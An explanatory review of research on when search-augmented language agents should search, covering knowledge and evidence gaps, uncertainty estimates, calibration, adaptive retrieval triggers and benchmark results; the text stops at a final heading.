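# Can language agents know when their own knowledge is insufficient?

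## What would it mean for a search agent to know that it does not know enough?

A search agent is a language model that can look things up while it works on a question. It writes some reasoning, sends a query to a search tool, reads the results, and repeats these steps until it gives an answer. OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research are well-known examples. *Am I on the Right Track?* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such agents with an older design, retrieval-augmented generation, which runs one search per question and puts the results into the model's prompt whether or not the model needs them. A search agent has to decide for itself whether it needs to search, both before the first query and after each batch of results.

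The decision can go wrong in two directions. An agent over-searches when it looks up something it could have answered alone, which wastes time and money and sometimes leads it to a wrong answer. It under-searches when it needs help but answers alone, giving the user a fluent guess. To avoid both, the agent needs some sense of the limits of what it has learned and of what it has found. Research on calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) mostly concerns what the model has learned. Query performance prediction, a technique from information retrieval, applies to what the agent has found. It estimates how good a set of search results is without a human judging them.

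### The search loop

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its trained weights, without looking anything up. Anything else has to come through the retriever, a program that takes a query and returns the best-matching passages from a collection. For example, *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 language models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The models searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia using the retriever E5, which compared numerical representations of the query and the passages and returned the top three matches.

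The model writes its output in labelled blocks. The prompt instructs it to reason in a "think" block every time it gets new information, and adds that "if you find you lack some knowledge, you can call a search engine". The prompt does not explain how the model should find out that it lacks knowledge. To search, the model writes a query in a "search" block. The software running the model then pauses it, runs the query, inserts the retrieved passages in an "information" block, and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model writes an "answer" block or reaches its limit on actions, which is four by default.

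In one short trajectory (the full record of a run), the model is asked whose death was the subject of a stage play and helped to end capital punishment in Australia. It writes in its think block that it needs to search for this, then repeats the question nearly word for word in the search block. The information block contains a Wikipedia passage on Ronald Ryan, the last person legally executed in Australia, whose hanging in 1967 set off huge protests and led to abolition. In a second think block, the model writes that it has found the answer, and it correctly gives "Ronald Ryan" in the answer block.

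In this run, the model did not try to recall the answer before it searched, so we cannot tell from the record whether it could have named Ryan unaided. The passage, as Jin and colleagues print it, covers the hanging, the protests and the abolition but does not mention a play, so the agent stopped with support for most of the question but without checking the rest.

### Two gaps, and three senses of "know"

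A search agent can lack knowledge or evidence. A knowledge gap is a question that the model cannot reliably answer from parametric knowledge, and it exists before any search. An evidence gap is a state partway through a run in which the results so far do not support an answer, and it can open or close with every query. An agent can have either gap without the other. For example, a model that learned the capital of France in training has an evidence gap but no knowledge gap if its search returns only pages about French cheese.

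Jin and colleagues print one failure in which a search agent answered without enough evidence. The agent was asked which award had shortlisted the book that grew out of the magazine article "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?". It ran three nearly identical searches and got back text about the magazine article each time. None of the results mentioned an award for the book, but the agent answered "National Magazine Award". The correct answer was the Pulitzer Prize.

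Search agents can miss gaps in their evidence partly because search tools rarely signal them. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) compares these tools with code interpreters. Broken code produces an error message, while a web search nearly always returns something, relevant or not, and agents treat the presence of results as a sign that the answer is right. More searching will not fix every gap, either. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) points out that the agent may already have the evidence in a form that hides what matters, and may need to sort it, compare it or break up a total. The paper adds that longer reasoning does not help when a fact is absent, just as nobody can work out the hidden faces of a scrambled Rubik's Cube by staring at the visible one.

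The word "know" also has three senses here. In the first, a model knows that it lacks an answer if its internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, contain that information. Researchers look for it by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from those numbers. In the second, the model knows if it can report that it lacks an answer, by writing "I don't know" or giving a low confidence. In the third, it knows if it acts accordingly, searching when it needs to and answering when it does not.

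A model's report of whether it needs help can differ from what it does. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared the two in seven models. They asked each model, without mentioning tools, whether it knew the answer or needed help, and separately observed whether it called a tool when one was available. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, mostly searched where it had reported a need, while GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting none. On a task that asked for descriptions of 500 people, places and other entities, Llama 3.2 3B searched every time and Mistral Small 3.1 never did. A model that always searches cannot be using its self-knowledge to decide, however accurate its reports are. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), a benchmark of agents' self-awareness, also separates self-knowledge from action, since an agent still has to use what it knows about itself to choose when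 to call a tool. A model's activations can also differ from its actions. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, traced most of the errors of four small models to the step from activations to action.

Action matters most to the user, but the other two senses help determine how to fix an agent that acts wrongly. If the model's activations contain no information about whether it knows enough, the model has to learn to represent this. If the information is there but doesn't affect the decision to search, the model has to learn to use it.

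### Measuring a knowledge gap

The natural way to quantify "cannot reliably answer" is the solve rate, the share of repeated attempts without search in which a given model answers the question correctly. If the model answers correctly in seven of ten such attempts, its estimated solve rate for that question is 0.7.

Turning a solve rate into a yes-or-no label requires a cut-off. Cheng and colleagues ran each question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and counted it as needing a tool if any attempt failed. A question with a true solve rate of 0.95 passes all ten attempts only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), so this strict standard labels roughly two in five such questions as knowledge gaps. *SearchArt* (2026), which builds training tasks for search agents, keeps a question only if one baseline model fails it on every attempt without tools. A question that a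 model gets right half the time would almost certainly be a gap by the first standard but not by the second. It is usually safer to keep the solve rate than the label.

A solve rate near zero is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the knowledge, the question may have several valid answers, or the answer key may be wrong. *SearchArt* therefore has the same baseline model try again with search tools. If the model reaches the reference answer at least once, the question is probably sound. Otherwise, the question goes through stronger checks.

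Whether a question needs search depends on the model answering it, so labeling each question once as "needs search" or "does not" won't work across models. Cheng and colleagues compared four models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same arithmetic and general-knowledge questions, and found many that one model answered correctly ten times out of ten but another missed. Such labels also go out of date. BrowseComp is a benchmark of obscure questions meant to require long browsing, yet *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that with every tool switched off, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of them and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20.4%. These figures somewhat overstate how reliably the models answer, since a question counts as answered if any of four attempts succeeds, and a model that solves a question only 25% of the time would pass that test about 68% of the time. Still, the two models' results differ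 enough that no single set of labels fits both. *LiveBrowseComp* addresses the problem with a set of 335 questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before the set was built. All the models it tested scored below 2% on them without tools, though later models, with later training data, may well do better.

Errors in marking answers also distort the solve rate. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is the same string as a reference answer (usually after tidying capitals and punctuation) and 0 otherwise. Answer F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Against the reference "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "McComb" gets an exact match of 0, a precision of 1, a recall of ½ and so an F1 of about 0.67. Both measures can mark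 a correct answer wrong, which makes an agent appear not to know something it does know. Jin and colleagues record a failure for Search-R1 on the title of Weezer's debut album because it answered "Weezer" and the reference was "The Blue Album", but the album's title is *Weezer* and "The Blue Album" is its nickname.

### When a search is worth making

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, come close to saying that knowing the solve rate exactly would settle whether to search. They argue that an agent should call external tools only when this is "epistemically necessary", meaning that it cannot complete the task reliably by reasoning over what it already has. Each model has its own knowledge boundary between the tasks it can do alone and those it cannot. The agent cannot see this boundary, so it estimates its chance of succeeding without tools. It calls a tool if the estimate is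 below some threshold and keeps reasoning otherwise.

Wang and colleagues object to needless delegation partly because it is wasteful, but their more striking reason is that it limits what the agent learns. If training rewards only correct answers, and a search tool reliably supplies them, then searching is the safe way to earn the reward. The model never has to reason through those questions itself, so training does little to strengthen its reasoning. This mechanism is plausible, but Wang and colleagues argue for it without an experiment that isolates it. The argument also applies only to training, because a deployed agent whose weights no longer change gains no skill by answering without search.

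There is better evidence for a simpler reason not to search, which is that searching can make answers less accurate. Wu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write 500 entity descriptions, once without search and once with it, and sorted them into low, middle and high bands of factual accuracy. With search, 44% of the 350 descriptions that had been low or middle moved up a band, while 32% of the 150 that had been high moved down.

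An obvious objection to Wang and colleagues is that checking something you already know can be worthwhile. A model with a solve rate of 0.9 is wrong one time in ten, which is a lot for a drug dose. Some users also need a source they can inspect. *Analytical Search* (2026), a proposal for search systems that support high-stakes decisions, builds in verification because people must be able to audit the conclusions, though it lets the system skip this step when confidence is already high. Wang and colleagues discuss rival views of agents (as planners, as reward-maximising learners, as coordinators of workflows), but not this objection. They could reply that the word "reliably" already covers it, since the designer can raise the threshold where stakes are high. That seems fair, but then the answer depends on where the threshold is set, which they leave to the designer's preferences about risk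 and efficiency.

Not all checking is useful. When asked for the birthplace of the singer behind the perfume Curious, Search-R1 first identified her as Britney Spears and then found a passage giving her birthplace as McComb, Mississippi. It then searched for the location of McComb, Mississippi. Jin and colleagues describe this last search as self-verification, but it is hard to see how any result could have changed the answer.

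Decision theory handles both kinds of check with one rule. Let *p₀* be the chance of a right answer without searching, *p₁* the chance with searching, *V* the value of a right answer and *c* the cost of the search. Answering now is worth *p₀V* on average, and searching first is worth *p₁V − c*. So the agent should search if

(*p₁* − *p₀*) × *V* > *c*.

With *V* set to 1, so that costs are fractions of the value of a right answer, the rule gives these verdicts:

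| Chance without search | Chance with search | Cost | Net gain from searching | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | +0.05 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 | −0.05 | No |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | +0.10 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.05 | +0.04 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.03 | No |

In the first three rows, the model's knowledge is the same and only the price of searching differs. When searching is free, any improvement justifies it. In the fourth row, the model mostly knows the answer, but checking it is still worthwhile. In the last row, the model has a wide knowledge gap that this search tool can hardly fill, so the agent should not pay to search and should probably decline to answer.

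If a wrong answer does active harm *L*, the left side becomes (*p₁* − *p₀*) × (*V* + *L*). Suppose a model is right 95% of the time alone and 99% with search, with *V* = 1 and a search cost of 0.15. When *L* = 0, searching is worth only 0.04, so the model should answer without it. When a wrong answer is as harmful as in the drug-dose case, say *L* = 9, searching is worth 0.4, well above the search cost.

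The rule also shows when a simple threshold on *p₀* is right. Searching can't raise the chance above 1, so the gain is at most 1 − *p₀*. Once *p₀* reaches 1 − *c/V*, which is 0.95 for a cost of 0.05, no search can be worth more than it costs, however good the tool. Below that point, the agent also needs some idea of how much the search will add. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish need, which depends on the model and the task, from utility, which also depends on the tool and is harder to predict.

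A good part of the value of search seems to lie in knowing which questions to search. On the entity task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 with no searches and 0.86 when it had to search every time. A policy that picked the better of the two outcomes for every entity would have scored 0.94 while searching on only 39% of them. When GPT-5.5 chose for itself, it searched on 32% and scored 0.85, no better than without search. The 0.94 is an upper bound, because the policy chooses with hindsight. Some of the gain is surely luck, since two runs of the same model differ by chance and the policy always keeps the better one.

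Searches come in sequences, which complicates the simple rule. The first query in the perfume case returned a singer's name but no birthplace, and it might have looked nearly worthless if the agent had had to answer right after it. Liu and colleagues write the rule in a more general form, which goes back to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information. At each point, the agent compares the value of every available way of improving its evidence, minus its cost, with the value of committing now. The value of a search depends on the decision the agent can reach later. In the simple rule, *p₁* therefore has to mean the chance of being right if the agent searches and then continues sensibly, and *c* has to include the further searches. After each batch of results, *p₀* becomes the chance of being right given the evidence so far, so the same rule covers both gaps.

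### Calibration and discrimination

No agent is given *p₀*. At best it has an estimate, such as a confidence level that it states or that a researcher computes from its outputs, and this estimate can be poor in two separate ways.

It can be the wrong size. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts *n* answers into bins by confidence and takes a weighted average of the mismatch in each:

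ECE = Σ_b (*n_b* / *n*) × |*acc_b* − *conf_b*|,

where *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, *acc_b* the share of them that are correct, and *conf_b* their average confidence. Zero is perfect.

It can also fail to sort. Discrimination is how well a score separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how often the right one has the higher score *s*, counting ties as half:

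AUROC = P(*s*_right > *s*_wrong) + ½ P(*s*_right = *s*_wrong).

A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

A model that states 80% confidence on every question and is right on 80 questions out of 100 has a calibration error of zero, because all its answers fall in one bin with confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.8. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Its stated confidence is therefore useless for picking out the 20 questions that need a search.

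We can use the decision rule to calculate how many points a model loses by being equally confident on every question. Suppose that searching always fixes a wrong answer, never spoils a right one, and subtracts 0.15 points. The model's estimated gain from searching is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on every question, so it searches either all 100 or none, depending on whether that gain exceeds the deduction. Here it does, so the model searches all 100 and scores 100 − 15 = 85. A model that could identify the 20 questions it would get wrong would search only those and score 97. If each search subtracted 0.25 points instead, the first model would search nothing and score 80, while the second would score 95.

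The reverse fault does just as much harm at first. A model that states 60% whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong, again with 80 right out of 100, has a perfect AUROC of 1 but a very high calibration error of 0.42. If its confidence is taken at face value, every search has an expected gain of at least 0.4, so it too searches all 100 questions and gets 85 right. But a developer who knows about this pattern can fix the problem by having the model search only when its confidence is below 55%, and it then gets the full 97. No such adjustment can help the model that always states 80%. When an agent has a fixed number of searches, say 20 for 100 questions, the size of the confidence scarcely matters as long as it ranks the questions correctly.

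## How well can a model's uncertainty before searching tell it when to search?

Before its first query, an agent has only the question and its trained weights, so any estimate of *p₀*, its chance of answering correctly without search, has to come from how the model behaves when it tries to answer. Researchers have built dozens of such estimates, and most carry some information. For one small, much-studied model, the better ones rank questions the model can answer above those it can't with an AUROC of roughly 0.6 to 0.75. That is well above chance, but an agent using these estimates still misses most of the possible benefit of choosing when to search.

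### Estimating the chance of a right answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest estimate multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For a question *x* and an answer *y* made of tokens *t₁* to *tₙ*,

P(*y* | *x*) = ∏ᵢ p(*tᵢ* | *x*, *t₁*, …, *tᵢ₋₁*).

Long answers get small products whether or not they are right, so researchers usually take the *n*th root. Another estimate also uses the tokens that the model did not choose. The entropy at position *i* is

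*Hᵢ* = −Σ_v *pᵢ*(*v*) ln *pᵢ*(*v*),

where *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Mean entropy averages *Hᵢ* over the answer, and max entropy takes the largest value. Both are nearly free, because the model computes these probabilities anyway, though some commercial models do not show them to users.

Token probabilities mix up doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. A model may be certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still split its probability between starting with "Canberra" and starting with "The capital". One way around this is to sample several answers to the same question and see whether they agree. Lexical similarity, for example, averages the word overlap between all pairs of *m* sampled answers:

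LS = (2 / *m*(*m* − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} sim(*yᵢ*, *yⱼ*).

Word overlap still penalises harmless rephrasing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore grouped the sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy over these groups,

SE = −Σ_c *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*. In the simplest version, that is the share of samples that fall in it.

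Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers name Canberra (three as "Canberra", two as "It's Canberra", one as "Canberra, in the ACT"), three name Sydney (two as "Sydney", one as "Sydney, New South Wales") and one names Melbourne. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

If every distinct wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be 1.70, and the model would look much less sure than it is. For ten samples, the entropy ranges from 0, when all the answers mean the same thing, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when each means something different.

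Semantic entropy does not show which group is right. A model that answered "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once would have an entropy of only 0.33, and a trigger based on that number would be less likely to start a search than in the first case. Every estimate based on agreement misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. Also, sampling ten answers may well use more resources than the search it is meant to avoid.

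A trained probe can estimate uncertainty in one pass through the model, which avoids most of the computation needed to sample several answers. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) sampled and grouped answers from a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, then trained probes to predict the resulting uncertainty labels from the model's hidden states (its internal activations). The probes predicted the labels well, and did better with hidden states from deeper layers.

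### Asking the model about itself

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) measured confidence more directly, using Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. To get a score called P(True), they showed the model a question with one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true, and read off the probability of the token for "true". For a second score, P(IK), short for "probability that I know", they sampled many answers to each training question, marked them, and trained the model with an added output to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. P(IK) is in effect a learned prediction of the solve rate.

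The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and P(True) improved when the model saw several of its own samples before judging one. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source document, as a search agent would need it to. But P(IK) transferred only partly to new kinds of question and was poorly calibrated on them.

Later results were less encouraging, at least for small open models. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 uncertainty estimates on Llama 3.1 8B, and P(True) ranked third from last at separating questions the model could answer from those it could not. Researchers also began to judge an estimate by whether using it to decide when to search produces better answers for less money, which good calibration alone does not guarantee.

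The last method is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. This works with any model, including those whose token probabilities are hidden, but the raw numbers can be far from the model's actual accuracy. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, asked Qwen3-8B how confident it was on PopQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and measured a calibration error of 0.618. The model answers only about 23% of these questions correctly without search, so if it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged roughly 84%.

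They then corrected the confidence scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from stated confidence to actual accuracy on a separate set of questions. This reduced the error to 0.029. The correction brings confidence closer to accuracy, but it can't improve how the scores rank the questions, because a rising function never reverses the order of two scores.

### From an estimate to a search trigger

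A search trigger is whatever makes an agent search at a given point. In 2023 and 2024, researchers built several triggers on estimates of the model's uncertainty. Agents that learn to search by reinforcement learning came later, and their appeal is partly due to the weaknesses of these triggers.

FLARE, from *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang and colleagues, 2023), checks an answer sentence by sentence. The model drafts its next sentence and keeps it if every token's probability is above a threshold. Otherwise, the system turns the draft into a query, retrieves passages, and has the model rewrite the sentence. Unusual wording can trigger a search as well as missing facts, and errors the model makes confidently do not trigger one. A false premise in the draft can also misdirect the search.

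DRAGIN (Su and colleagues, 2024) tries to ignore the tokens that don't matter. It gives each token a score

*Sᵢ* = *Hᵢ* × *aᵢ* × *sᵢ*,

where *Hᵢ* is the token's entropy, *aᵢ* is the largest attention weight on it from later tokens (a measure of how much the rest of the text draws on it), and *sᵢ* is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 otherwise. A score above a threshold triggers a search, and DRAGIN builds the query from the earlier words with the highest attention weights. Filtering out common words deals with some of FLARE's false alarms. Confident errors still get through, and somebody still has to choose the threshold.

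SeaKR (Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares hidden states instead of words. It samples several answers, takes the model's hidden state at the end of each, and calculates a determinant that grows as these vectors spread apart. If the determinant exceeds a threshold, SeaKR searches and keeps the passage that reduces it most. This catches disagreement that token probabilities miss, but it requires access to the model's internals and many calls to the model. Like semantic entropy, it also misses mistakes that the model repeats across samples.

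The other two triggers learn the decision from labelled examples. Self-RAG (Asai and colleagues, 2024) trains the model to write special markers in its output, including one that signals retrieval, and searches when that marker's probability is high enough. GPT-4 originally produced the labels by judging whether outside documents would help with each piece of text. The model therefore learns to search when a text looks as though it needs a source, which is not necessarily when the model lacks the knowledge.

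Adaptive-RAG (Jeong and colleagues, 2024) keeps the answering model unchanged and trains a small classifier to choose between no search, one search and repeated searches based on the question. Each training question is labeled with the simplest strategy that produced a right answer. If all three failed, the label is based on the question's dataset, with one search for datasets of single-fact questions and repeated searches for datasets whose questions combine several facts. The classifier has no access to the answering model's state, and some of its training labels would be wrong for a different model.

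### Thirty-five methods on the same questions

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether these more complex methods beat a plain uncertainty score. They compared 35 methods: eight published pipelines, including every trigger described above except Self-RAG, and the 27 uncertainty estimates. All of them used Llama 3.1 8B and a keyword-based retriever over Wikipedia. The test had 500 questions from each of six datasets. Natural Questions (NQ), SQuAD and TriviaQA mostly need one fact, while 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki), HotpotQA and MuSiQue need several. They used three metrics for answer quality, two for efficiency and five for self-knowledge.

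To decide when to search based on an uncertainty estimate, they trained a small classifier on its scores for each dataset. If the classifier predicted that the model would answer wrongly without searching, the system searched once. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer, with searches and model calls per question averaged over the six datasets. The last row is a policy with perfect hindsight, which searches only when the model's own answer was wrong.

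| Method | NQ | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Searches | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always search once | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FLARE | 45.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 9.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
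| SeaKR | 40.6 | 26.8 | 65.6 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 11.8 | 1.6 | 13 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6 | 28.6 | 62.8 | 45.4 | 41.4 | 14.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Lexical similarity | 51.2 | 31.8 | 64.6 | 37.6 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Mean entropy | 49.8 | 31.4 | 65.0 | 37.8 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Perfect hindsight | 60.8 | 36.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 16.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

On the single-fact questions, the simple scores matched or beat the pipelines with much less computation. On NQ, for instance, lexical similarity beat DRAGIN with about a quarter of the searches. Rowen Hybrid, the most computationally demanding pipeline, checks whether answers agree across languages and models. It needed 55 model calls per question on NQ, but its score of 49.4% was still slightly below that of lexical similarity.

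Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the two groups as comparable on the harder questions. That seems generous for 2Wiki, where DRAGIN scored 45.6% and the best of the 27 estimates scored 38.4%. But the pipelines could search several times, while the methods using the estimates could search only once, so this gap probably reflects the value of repeated searching more than better decisions about when to search.

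The simple scores' win is also less impressive than it looks. On four of the six datasets, the leading estimates sent at least nine in ten questions to search, so they could hardly do better or worse than always searching. They were selective only on NQ and TriviaQA. On NQ, lexical similarity searched on 58% of questions and scored 1.6 points more than always searching, but the standard deviation of these accuracies is about 2 points. On TriviaQA, it searched on just 22% and scored 3.6 points more, which is stronger evidence. Some of the estimates also look more efficient than they are. Their reported number of model calls is one plus the number of searches, even for lexical similarity, which needs several sampled answers. The count seems to leave out the extra samples, though this doesn't affect mean entropy.

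In the hindsight row, the model answered 60.8% of NQ questions correctly with search, without it, or both. It got 44.6% right without search, so searching corrected its answers to another 16.2% of all questions. But it got only 49.6% right with search, so searching also led it to wrong answers on 11.2% that it had answered correctly alone. On TriviaQA, search turned more right answers wrong (12.6%) than wrong answers right (10.0%). Some of these changes must be luck, but a better trigger could still improve accuracy considerably.

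### Good answers without self-knowledge

Answer quality depends on the retriever and the number of searches as well as on the trigger, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how well each method's score separated questions that the model could answer alone from the rest. These are the AUROC values:

| Method | NQ | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
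| FLARE | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Mean entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

DRAGIN gave some of the best answers, but its uncertainty score identified what the model knew only about as well as chance. Its answers were good because it searched a lot, so their accuracy doesn't show that it could tell what the model knew.

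SeaKR had the opposite problem. On SQuAD and TriviaQA, its score was the best in the table at separating questions the model got right from those it got wrong, but its threshold was so low that it searched on every question in both datasets. A developer could fix that by raising the threshold. No threshold would help on 2Wiki, where SeaKR's AUROC was 0.37, meaning its score tended to indicate more uncertainty about questions the model got right than about those it got wrong. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that internal states may reveal less about questions that require combining several facts.

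Of the 27 uncertainty estimates, those based on token probabilities were generally best at self-knowledge. The two that led to the best answers, one of which was lexical similarity, measured agreement between samples. Semantic entropy ranked ninth for both self-knowledge and answer quality, behind mean entropy. This may be because the answers in these datasets are short, so their wording varies little and grouping them by meaning has little effect.

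The uncertainty estimates had an advantage in all these results, because each used a classifier trained on the dataset being tested, while the pipelines kept their original settings. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, for every pair of datasets. Answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%. The accuracy of the self-knowledge judgments often fell much further and never improved. Answer accuracy held up partly because the systems tended to search more when the classifiers were unreliable, which is usually a decent policy but no longer saves much money.

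A test on real users' questions gave similar results. The company MTS AI supplied 1,659 factual queries, with human ratings from 0 to 1 of how useful each answer was with and without search results. Never searching scored 0.442 and always searching scored 0.736. An ideal trigger, choosing with perfect hindsight, would have scored 0.743 while searching on only 48% of queries. The real triggers fell far short of that. Using SAR, an estimate that weights each token's entropy by its relevance, kept the score at 0.728 but meant searching on 91% of queries. Using mean entropy meant searching on 42% and scored 0.601, only slightly better than the score of about 0.565 expected from searching on a random 42%.

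The study tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and larger models may judge their own knowledge better. Still, its results are a good reason to distrust any claim that a search trigger detects missing knowledge if the only evidence is that the answers improved.

### Missing knowledge and competing answers

Sampled answers can also disagree for reasons other than missing knowledge. Suppose ten answers to "Who is the head coach of Chelsea?" name three people who have all held the job, with six answers naming the first, three the second and one the third. Semantic entropy is 0.90, as in the Canberra example, but the model has learned that all three held the job and has trouble choosing between them.

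Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, propose that an uncertain model should search for some questions and reason for longer on others. The coach of Forest Green Rovers, a much smaller football club than Chelsea, may hardly appear in the training data. Reasoning can't recover a name the model never learned, so the system should search. For Chelsea's coach, they suggest that the model reason for longer, listing the coaches it remembers and picking the most recent.

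Their design runs two probes on the model's hidden states in a single pass before the model answers. One predicts how often the fact occurred in the pretraining data, and a low count indicates missing knowledge. The other predicts the entropy over competing versions of the fact in that data, and high entropy indicates conflict. The entropy is 0 if every mention gives the same version and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if two versions are equally common. The system searches when the predicted count is too low, reasons for longer when the predicted entropy is too high, and answers directly otherwise.

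Dey and colleagues have not yet reported results for these probes. They used semantic entropy and a score built from token entropies to decide when Llama 2 7B should search on Natural Questions. Semantic entropy improved on never searching by 5.9% and on always searching by 3.3%. The token-based score improved on them by 4.7% and 2.1%, respectively. These gains support uncertainty-based search in general, but neither score distinguishes missing knowledge from conflict. Training the probes also requires counts from the pretraining data, which few developers publish.

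*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even a combination of many uncertainty scores did not separate ambiguity from missing knowledge, and that adding a classifier for ambiguous questions made a model's errors easier to predict. Mutual information, a score designed to account for ambiguity, did very badly, especially on AmbigQA, a dataset in which people labelled the ambiguous questions.

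I am less confident about the proposed remedy than about the distinction. By reasoning, a model can identify the latest Chelsea coach in its training data, but it cannot find out whether the club hired someone else after training ended. For facts that change, conflicting memories are themselves a good reason to search. If the user's question is ambiguous, it may be best to ask what they meant.

### Giving the agent its odds

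The systems above use a fixed rule to turn the uncertainty score into a decision. *Calibrate-Then-Act* instead puts the numbers in the prompt and lets the model reason about them. The agent can answer at once or search first, but a right answer after a search is worth only a fraction γ of its normal value. Searching is therefore worthwhile when γ × *p₁* ≥ *p₀*, a version of the earlier cost-benefit rule in which searching reduces the reward by a fixed proportion. When Qwen3-8B always searched on PopQA, it was right 57.8% of the time. If *p₁* is 0.578 and γ is 0.5, the agent should answer without searching only if *p₀* is above about 0.29. If γ is 0.2, the threshold drops to about 0.12.

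Ding and colleagues first tested whether the model could do this sort of reasoning at all. In a puzzle with three boxes, one of which held a prize, the agent could check a box for a penalty or commit to one. Given the probability for each box, Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of games. Without the probabilities, which are needed to calculate the best move, it did so in 23%. It did so in only 20% when it had the probabilities but its step-by-step reasoning was turned off, which suggests that it needed that reasoning to use them.

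They then gave it 1,000 real questions from PopQA, varying γ between 0.1 and 0.65. The prompt contained the model's corrected confidence as the estimate of *p₀*.

| Policy | Questions searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
| Model decides from the question and the cost | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| Model also gets the estimates | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

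The estimates added 0.010 to the reward, which is about the size of the sampling error in either average. Most of the improvement over the fixed policies came from letting the model reason about the question. The estimates changed the model's behavior more clearly than its reward. Without them, it tended to answer if it had a plausible candidate and search otherwise, largely regardless of the penalty for searching. With them, it searched more when the penalty was low.

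Results from a coding task suggest that training on rewards does not automatically produce the same flexibility. The agent had to read a data file whose format it could partly guess from the file's name, and it could either test its guess or run its code immediately. After reinforcement learning, the ordinary agent always tested first, whatever the penalties. An agent trained with explicit estimates of the likely format adjusted its choice to the penalties and earned an average reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the ordinary agent, which is again a small difference.

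### How often current models guess

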